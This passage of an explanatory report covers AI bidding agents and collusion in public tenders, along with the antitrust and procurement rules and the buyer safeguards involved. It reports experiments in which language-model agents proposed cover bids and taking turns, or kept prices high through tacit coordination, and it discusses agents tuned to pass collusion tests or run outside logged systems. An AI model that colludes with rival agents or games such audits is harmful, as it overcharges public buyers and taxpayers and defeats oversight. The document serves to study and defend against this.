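RealPage, another supplier of rental-pricing software, settled with the US Justice Department in November 2025. According to Glad, the consent judgment limits it to rental data at least 12 months old and bars it from reporting rents for areas smaller than a state. The judgment also requires a court-appointed monitor and a written antitrust policy. RealPage can keep selling software that recommends prices.

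The same terms, applied to a bidding tool, would stop it from passing one supplier's plans to another but would do little about tacit coordination. The rental judgment addresses non-public data, but an agent can detect undercutting from the public record of a US bid opening.

Glad also said that a large language model could become the hub of a price-fixing agreement if competing firms put confidential data into it, each knowing that the data will shape the prices the model recommends to the others. Most AI providers, Glad said, train their models on users' inputs by default. Glad described this as a preview of the questions prosecutors are considering, not a new theory for bringing charges.

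For a general-purpose model, this seems unlikely to matter much in any particular tender. A provider usually takes months to train and release a new model, and by then the buyer has probably awarded the contract. Business customers can also often opt out of training on their data. A more plausible hub is a specialised bidding product that looks up its customers' current estimates in a shared database each time it recommends a price.

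### Agents that exchange messages

If one supplier's agent proposes a minimum bid and another accepts, this looks like ordinary bid rigging. Messages in the chat experiments described earlier included proposals for cover bids and taking turns, which closely resemble conduct that juries convict people for. In August 2026, an Oklahoma jury convicted an erosion-control company and two of its staff after hearing that competitors had divided contracts by region and submitted intentionally high bids. The case involved more than $100 million in publicly funded contracts, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), and individuals face up to ten years in prison.

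When no person knew about the messages, it is hard to decide whose agreement it is. Glad would look for intent in a person's choice to feed information into a system and rely on its output. This test clearly covers a manager who sends an agent to make a deal with competitors. It fits less well if a manager gives a general-purpose agent an email account to arrange subcontracts and the agent starts fixing prices on its own. The manager's criminal liability would be doubtful at first, but much less doubtful if the manager later read the messages and kept using the agent.

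Glad cites Asil and Wollmann (2023), who concluded that criminal liability is probable when an AI tool communicates with a competitor's pricing manager. In Europe, the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm much like an employee under the firm's control. Companies there can already be fined when employees collude without their managers' knowledge, so a company would struggle to defend itself by arguing that its agent acted alone.

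A proposal that the rival ignores isn't an agreement under Section 1. The Federal Trade Commission has nevertheless treated unanswered invitations to collude as unfair methods of competition.

### What the logs could prove

Glad expects automation to help prosecutors, because every automated bid, query to a bidding assistant and change of settings leaves a record. Engineers, data scientists and salespeople may know how a tool works, and any of them could report it. In January 2026, the Justice Department paid its first antitrust whistleblower reward, $1 million, for information about rigged online auctions of used vehicles.

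These records should be very good at revealing messages, shared data and incriminating prompts, but less useful against tacit coordination. An agent might write that undercutting will start a price war, but this shows only that it anticipated its rival's response, which the law allows. Such notes can also mislead, since Tran and Yu found models that wrote about retaliation but never retaliated.

The standard of proof is another obstacle. In a September 2026 speech summarised by Morrison Foerster, Glad pointed out that *Cornish-Adebiyi* is a civil case at an early stage, whereas a criminal prosecutor must prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt. However, prosecutors don't need to show that defendants knew they were committing a crime, and a lawyer's approval of the software is no defence.

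### What bidders certify, and when buyers can exclude them

Procurement rules add duties that don't apply in hotel or rental markets. Under the codified version of the US acquisition rules, suppliers seeking most larger fixed-price federal contracts must sign a certificate of independent price determination. They certify that, in setting their prices, they did not try to restrict competition by consulting, communicating or agreeing with a competitor about the price, the decision to bid or the method of calculating the price. They also certify that they haven't knowingly disclosed their price to a competitor, directly or indirectly, before the bids are opened.

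The certificate is broader than Section 1 in one respect, because a communication can make it false even if nobody reaches an agreement. An agent's unanswered email proposing a minimum bid might be enough. Uploading a planned bid to a tool that uses it to advise competitors could count as indirect disclosure if the supplier knew how the tool worked. But an agent that only reads published results neither communicates with competitors nor discloses its bid, so the supplier could honestly sign the certificate.

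The certificate is also written as if a person chose the price. The signatory must either be the person in the company responsible for determining the prices or have written authority to sign for that person. If software sets the bid without review, the company still has to name someone, but that person may not know why the agent chose that figure, and the wording doesn't require them to find out.

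The codified rules require federal officials to report suspicious patterns to the Justice Department, including simultaneous price increases and "follow-the-leader pricing". Tacit coordination could produce either pattern. A report can start an investigation, but it doesn't make the pricing unlawful.

In the EU, the 2014 procurement directive lets a public buyer exclude a supplier if the buyer has "sufficiently plausible indications" that the supplier entered into agreements with others to distort competition. The buyer doesn't need to wait for a competition authority's decision. This lowers the amount of evidence needed, but the evidence must still indicate an agreement. Bids that match for years might justify further questions, but they wouldn't justify exclusion if tacit coordination explained them equally well. The single regulation that the Commission proposed in September 2026 could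 change the wording, but until the EU adopts it, the directive applies.

Another EU rule might apply to bidders that share software. In a 2022 case about two bus companies with the same owner, the Court of Justice held that the principle of equal treatment can prevent a buyer from awarding a contract to linked bidders whose tenders weren't independent of each other. The ruling concerned firms that formed a single economic unit, and extending it to unrelated firms that use the same bidding agent would be a large step because their owners would still have opposing interests.

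Under the UK's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, buyers must generally exclude a supplier that the competition authority has found to be in a cartel, unless the supplier shows that it has put things right. They may also exclude a supplier if they themselves consider that it has joined an unlawful agreement or concerted practice. As in the EU, tacit coordination alone isn't enough to exclude a supplier.

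### New laws on pricing algorithms

California has gone further than most places. Its Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, applies to any "common pricing algorithm", which it defines as a method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price. The definition isn't limited to rents or confidential data, so it could cover a bidding tool that learns from published results. The law also makes it easier for plaintiffs to get a case past the first stage. But it prohibits using or distributing such a tool only as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or when someone coerces another person into adopting its recommended price. So two suppliers that use separate agents, or independently choose the same one, are still outside the law if nobody coerces them.

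New York passed a law in 2025 against certain algorithmic tools for setting rents. It doesn't cover bids, and a federal court has since blocked part of it, according to PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026). A bill reintroduced in the US Senate in 2025, the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, would presume an agreement in some cases where competitors share non-public data through a pricing algorithm. That presumption could help prove an agreement where bidders pool cost estimates, but not where their agents read public bid records.

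Singapore's competition authority warned in November 2026 that AI systems could learn to coordinate prices with competitors. Xinhua's *Singapore watchdog flags AI risks to competition, consumers* (2026) reports the warning but mentions no new rule.

### Should the law reach further?

Harrington (2018) makes the best-known case for widening the law in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*. Courts look for communication because they can't observe the strategies in managers' heads. A pricing program contains its strategy, so an authority can examine the code or test how it responds. Harrington therefore proposes prohibiting certain pricing algorithms outright, in particular those that keep prices high by rewarding rivals for holding a price and punishing them for cutting it. An authority would identify them with tests such as undercutting the algorithm's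 price and observing its response.

Turner made the traditional objection to outlawing tacit collusion in 1962. He argued that a seller in a concentrated market behaves rationally when it considers how its rivals will react, and that a court can't sensibly order it to stop. Posner disagreed in 1969 and wanted the law to cover tacit collusion. As a judge in 2015, however, he wrote an opinion holding that it doesn't, and asked how a seller in such a market would decide what price to charge if tacit collusion were illegal.

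In theory, the law could require bidding agents to bid the competitive benchmark in tenders. But a court enforcing this rule would have to estimate costs, spare capacity and expected competition in every industry that sells to the government. Harrington's proposal partly avoids this problem because it prohibits a way of responding to rivals rather than a price.

The experiments suggest a different weakness in the proposal, which is that a ban on reward and punishment would miss many agents that overcharge because they have learned poorly or start from a high price. Most of the language models that Tran and Yu tested didn't punish undercutting, and the Q-learning agents that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied usually cut their prices even when a rival raised its own. The ban could also catch innocent agents, since a program that maximizes only current profit will often lower its price when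 a rival does.

Banning agents from using rivals' past bids wouldn't solve this either. Human estimators could still read the same records, and Courthoud's sellers reached high prices without seeing their rivals' prices. The regret audit described earlier would catch more of the conduct that costs buyers money, but a firm could fail it without intending to collude or even knowing that its software was at fault.

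That makes criminal penalties hard to justify for agents that have neither communicated nor shared data. A civil rule allowing an authority to order a supplier to retrain or replace its agent is easier to defend, because a mistaken finding would lead to a software update rather than a prison sentence. The authority would still have to show that the new agent bids lower, and current tests aren't reliable enough to show that for a single program in a real tender.

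## What can a buyer do to make coordination harder?

Attracting more bidders is the best-supported measure, since it lowers prices in theory, in experiments with students and in most simulations with software agents. A strict ceiling price limits how much the buyer can overpay if bidders coordinate anyway. Publishing less after an award might weaken coordination between agents that read past bids, but it also makes corruption harder to spot and is often illegal. Measures aimed at the AI tools are almost untested, although some would cost very little.

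### What to publish after an award

Simple learning agents began to bid competitively in Banchio and Skrzypacz's auctions once they could see the winning bid. But the same information also lets bidders notice an undercut and respond to it. Which effect is stronger should depend on how the bidding software uses the information. An agent that only calculates what each of its possible bids would have earned cannot punish a rival, so more information should make it more competitive. But an agent that chooses its next bid in response to its rivals' last ones can use the information to punish undercutting.

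Language-model agents usually read the full record before bidding, so a buyer facing them has more reason to worry that they will police one another's bids. In Keppo and colleagues' simulated market, hiding one seller's prices from the other cut the excess over the competitive price from 22% to 7%. Dufwenberg and Gneezy's human bidders also kept prices higher when they could see earlier losing bids. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation by Asker and colleagues (2020) in which two firms repeatedly submit sealed bids to buy stock for their inventories. Sharing information lowered the firms' bids and raised their profits when they planned ahead, but made almost no difference when they considered only the current auction. Lower bids from these buyers correspond to higher bids from sellers in a tender.

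Withholding information can backfire, though. Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*, simulated two Q-learning sellers in a market where the cheaper one gets all the customers, as in a tender. Demand was randomly high or low. In theory, patient sellers should profit from knowing the level of demand, because they can adjust their high price to it. Less patient sellers should lose from knowing, because they can see when undercutting is most profitable. The simulations produced the opposite result, and patient sellers earned more when they didn't know the level of demand.

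Based on a simulation, Wang and Ye warn that restricting information could strengthen coordination. But the simulated sellers could always see each other's last prices, so the result applies more to publishing forecasts of future work than to publishing bids. The OECD advises buyers to leave the exact value and date of each tender out of their annual plans, but the simulation is a reason to doubt that this always helps.

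A buyer could also publish the losing bids late. In the simple theory, a delay matters only if it lets an undercutter win enough contracts before its rivals find out. With monthly tenders and an interest rate of 10%, the delay would have to exceed 2.3 years for five bidders and 7.3 years for two. The rivals would probably guess from their own losses long before then that someone was undercutting them. Keppo and colleagues' agents were more sensitive to missing data than the theory predicts, so a shorter delay might help, but nobody appears to have tested one.

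The law limits how much bid information a buyer can withhold. US buyers have to open sealed bids in public. European buyers have more freedom, and the 2014 directive lets them withhold award information that might prejudice fair competition. In a 2024 survey of 40 countries, the OECD found that 38 require buyers to announce awards and 31 require them to disclose the price, but only 15 require them to publish evaluation reports. The UK has moved towards "transparency by default" under its new procurement law.

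The OECD's *Guidelines for Fighting Bid Rigging in Public Procurement* (2025) tell buyers to avoid public bid openings wherever possible and to consider carefully which results to publish. This advice conflicts with the US practice of opening bids publicly, which exists to keep officials honest. Corruption is a real danger, since more than half of the foreign bribery cases that the OECD has examined involved public contracts. Finland's open spending portal shows both the benefit and the risk of publishing data. According to the OECD, its data led to high-profile media investigations and revealed that one ministry's stationery costs were 1,000 times another's, but suppliers also use it for market research.

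A reasonable compromise would be to publish the winner and the price immediately, send every bid to auditors and the competition authority, and release the losing bids to the public later. Investigators could still screen the bids for collusion, while agents would have less information to react to. This would do little against bidders that take turns winning, because they can monitor one another from the winners' names alone.

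### More bidders or a lower ceiling

Both measures lower the price when suppliers compete, but they work differently when suppliers coordinate. The table shows what the buyer pays on average in the earlier example, where each supplier's private cost lies between 0 and 1. If no supplier bids below the ceiling, the buyer can get the work done another way for 1.

| Suppliers and ceiling | Suppliers compete | Suppliers all bid the ceiling |
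|---|---|---|
| Two, ceiling of 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Two, ceiling of 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Three, ceiling of 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Three, ceiling of 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

When suppliers compete, adding a third bidder saves the buyer more than setting the best possible price ceiling. This agrees with Bulow and Klemperer (1996), cited by Rawat, who found that one more bidder is worth more to an auctioneer than any reserve price. But if the third bidder joins in the coordination, adding it saves nothing, while the lower ceiling still cuts the price by more than a third. The ceiling therefore protects the buyer if suppliers coordinate, and adding a bidder saves the most if it makes coordination fail.

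Adding bidders often makes coordination fail. In the Exeter experiment, groups of four students who did not communicate ended up with prices far closer to cost than pairs did, and Tai's learning agents bid much lower with three sellers than with two. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations, a third bidder also made low bids (the equivalent of high bids in a tender) harder to sustain, although raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 brought them back. The evidence is less reassuring for language-model agents, since five sellers in Keppo and colleagues' study still charged about 15% more than the competitive price.

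To attract bidders, the OECD recommends simple specifications, faster payment and no unnecessary turnover or experience requirements. Its October 2026 report on competition in public procurement identifies similar barriers, according to Nordqvist's *Fewer bidders can make public contracts harder for businesses and taxpayers* (2026). The report treats single-bid contracts as a warning sign, but not as proof of collusion, because there may be few qualified suppliers. More bidders means more money spent on losing bids. If each bid costs 3% of the contract's value to prepare, three extra bidders cost their industry another 9%, which suppliers have to recover.

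The ceiling also has drawbacks. With two suppliers and a ceiling of 0.5, a quarter of tenders would attract no acceptable bid, which is a serious problem for work such as repairing a bridge. A published ceiling also gives agents an obvious price to settle on. The OECD therefore tells buyers to keep any reference price secret and to base it on thorough market research. Research is safer than relying on past bids, which may already be too high, as they were in Ticino.

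An experiment by Banchio and Skrzypacz suggests how an unpredictable secret ceiling might affect bids. They added an outside bidder who bid at random against two learning agents. For the agents, this is the same as a random secret ceiling, because a bid above either one loses. In procurement terms, the agents mostly bid 0.35 to 0.40, far below the average of 0.76 without the outsider but still well above the competitive bids of 0.05 to 0.10. If the random number were a ceiling instead of a rival bid, more than a third of tenders would fail. When they instead set a fixed reserve price, it mainly eliminated the outcomes that were best for the bidders.

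### Larger and less predictable tenders

If tenders are rare, rivals have to wait a long time to punish a supplier that undercuts them. The table converts the earlier patience thresholds into the longest interval between tenders at which suppliers could still hold the ceiling price, assuming a 10% interest rate.

| Costs and scheme | Two bidders | Five bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, known costs, lottery at the ceiling | 7.3 years | 2.3 years |
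| Equal, known costs, taking turns | 5.0 years | 1.6 years |
| Private costs, lottery at the ceiling | 1.6 years | 10 months |

Moving from monthly to annual tenders would be enough only in the bottom right-hand case, with five bidders and private costs. With two bidders, the gap between tenders would have to be impractically long for most buyers. Attracting new bidders and holding tenders less often therefore work best together.

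Even then, suppliers could collude on a lower price. Two suppliers with private costs that bid halfway between the competitive bid and the ceiling could sustain collusion with tenders up to 7.3 years apart, provided each could tell when the other had cheated. That would be difficult, because a low bid might only reflect a low cost.

Varying the size of contracts can also help, since an unexpectedly large contract tempts suppliers to undercut one another. The OECD recommends irregular schedules and quantities for this reason. None of the experiments with language-model agents described above varied contract size, so the argument rests on theory. The tactic also works less well if agents know a large contract is coming, because they can plan for it, and a buyer that must justify its budget in public can't keep many large projects secret.

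Bundling several contracts into one makes tenders larger and less frequent, but it may exclude small firms. Splitting a contract into lots brings small firms in, but it adds administration and loses economies of scale. The OECD warns against setting the number of lots equal to the number of bidders or a multiple of it. If five suppliers face five lots of similar value, each can take one without any discussion. Three unequal lots would leave two of those suppliers with nothing and a good reason to undercut.

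The OECD suggests using the same forms and standard terms across tenders to make bidding cheaper. This conflicts with the goal of making coordination harder, because standard terms also make tenders easier to compare, and an agent needs that comparison to interpret a rival's bid. A buyer with few bidders should probably standardise the paperwork anyway and vary the quantities and dates.

### Ties and auction formats

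Agents that settle on the same bid depend on the tie-breaking rule to share the work. If the buyer breaks every tie in favor of the same supplier, the others earn nothing by matching its bid and have to undercut it or take turns winning. Taking turns requires agents to give more weight to future profits, so the rule makes coordination a little harder. The rule has almost no downside when ties are rare, but agents could evade it by bidding a cent apart and alternating who bids lower. The OECD recommends adding criteria to resolve ties, investigating identical bids and considering a new tender.

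Changing the auction format is riskier. Banchio and Skrzypacz's agents stayed competitive in second-price auctions, even with a third bidder or a random outsider. But agents that can take turns might collude very profitably in a second-price tender, which pays the winner the second-lowest bid. Suppose one supplier bids its cost and the other bids the ceiling. The low bidder wins and receives the ceiling price. Its rival can't profit by undercutting, because the buyer would then pay it only the first supplier's very low bid. Two bidders need almost no patience to sustain this arrangement, whereas taking turns in an ordinary tender requires a discount factor of 0.62.

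Rawat's simulations also found no auction format that was better in every case. The format made little difference when the bidders were Q-learning agents with fixed values. Second-price auctions earned the seller more when the bidders were contextual bandits, which are learning programs that take account of the features of each auction, while first-price auctions earned more when the bidders used budget-pacing software. A buyer would need to know what software its suppliers use before choosing a format, and an update to that software could make the choice wrong.

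*Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* (Kudva, Dowling and Aswani, 2025) proposes a more radical format for selling several identical items. A machine-learning classifier predicts which bidders are colluding. The auction then sets one price using only the bids of bidders classified as honest, and the suspected colluders can buy only what is left. The paper's theoretical bounds imply that wrongly suspecting an honest bidder does more harm than missing a colluder, and the machine-learning screens for bid rigging raise too many false alarms for this use. The format also suits single-contract tenders poorly, because nothing would be left for suspected bidders.

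### Asking bidders about their software

Buyers can already ask bidders for a good deal of information. The OECD recommends that they disclose their owners, subcontractors and relevant ties to other companies, sign a certificate that they prepared their bids independently, and report any communication with competitors. Its checklist for designing tenders doesn't mention AI bidding tools. A buyer could add a few questions to the same form:

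- Did software recommend or set the price, and could a person change it?
- Which company supplied the software, and which underlying model does it use?
- Does it use non-public data from other suppliers?
- When did the supplier last change the model or its instructions?

An authority would learn from these answers which bidders share a vendor and whether prices rose after two of them adopted the same tool. The answers wouldn't directly lower bids, and no experiment shows whether disclosure changes what AI agents bid.

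The disclosure form would add little work for a supplier that knows the answers, but small firms may not know which model their vendor uses, so the vendor should have to tell them. The main risk is that two suppliers that learn they use the same agent may find it easier to predict each other's bids, so the buyer should keep the answers confidential. Confidentiality would also meet most objections about trade secrets. A dishonest supplier could claim that an employee chose the price after reading the software's recommendation, so a separate record-keeping rule would help.

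A buyer could require suppliers to keep records of the agent's inputs, instructions, messages and recommended bid, along with any changes made by staff, until some years after the award. These records are cheap to store, but protecting the cost estimates and personal data in them is a greater burden, and authorities should need a specific reason to see them. To guard against later tampering, the supplier could submit a digital fingerprint of the records with its bid. This is a short code that would no longer match if the records were changed.

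A buyer could require suppliers to log their bidding agents' activity, but the logs would reveal messages and shared data more readily than tacit coordination. A supplier could also evade the rule by running a second copy of the agent outside the logged system and typing in its answer.

### Counting decision-makers

Five companies bidding for a contract may be making fewer than five independent decisions, which can cost the buyer money even if each bid looks competitive. Suppose two suppliers' bids are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The lower bid averages 0.33 if the bids are independent and 0.50 if they are always identical, but each supplier's own bidding record looks the same in both cases.

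Xu and colleagues propose counting independent decision-makers. They use the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the bidders' market shares. When they merged the 40 bidding names in their Ethereum auctions into the 23 operators behind them, the index rose by 247.5%, and by 324.5% when they also grouped bidders that behaved alike.

If four suppliers each win a quarter of the work in a tender, the Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index is 0.25. If three of them let one vendor's agent set their bids, counting that vendor as a single decision-maker raises the index to 0.625, equivalent to 1.6 equal bidders. A rule requiring at least three bids would offer little protection if that vendor's agent set all three.

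However, a shared model is a much weaker link between bidders than a shared owner. Xu and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.053 between agents running the same language model, which would remove about 3% of the benefit of a second bid in the example above. Mixing models doesn't reliably lower prices either. The link is more worrying if one vendor controls the agents' instructions, combines their data or trained them together. A buyer should therefore treat a shared vendor as a reason to ask questions or look for more bidders. Rejecting bids because they share a model could force small suppliers to build their own tools or stop bidding.

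Xu and colleagues also suggest that a regulator could require a higher temperature, since the correlation fell as answers became more random. The correlation was small to begin with, so this would probably achieve little, and it would make suppliers' bids more erratic.

### Testing agents before they bid

A buyer could require vendors to test their agents in simulated tenders before suppliers use them. Testers would set each bidder's costs, have several copies of the agent bid against one another and against other products, and force one bidder to undercut the others. The vendor could protect most trade secrets by letting testers query the agent without seeing its code.

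Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation controls from shared environments where several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules. A procurement portal could be such an environment. No supplier can control its rivals' agents, but the buyer can require every agent to pass a test before it gets access. This would be difficult today. Among the gaps Reid and colleagues identify are methods for evaluating several agents together and standards for identifying an agent. Without reliable identification, a buyer can't be sure that the agent submitting a bid is the one that passed the test.

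A model that passes a collusion test might still collude when a supplier uses it. Changing a single clause in the prompt changed how GPT-4 bid in Fish and colleagues' auctions, so a supplier could change an approved model's behavior by adding a sentence to its instructions. Vendors could also tune their agents to the test, and each update would require a new test. Random checks using the instructions in a supplier's retained logs would be harder to game.

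Testing makes the most sense for frequent purchases of standard products from a few suppliers, where coordination is most plausible and one vendor's test could cover hundreds of tenders. For a small contract that comes up every few years, testing could easily cost more than it saves, and requiring it might drive away a bidder who would have lowered the price.
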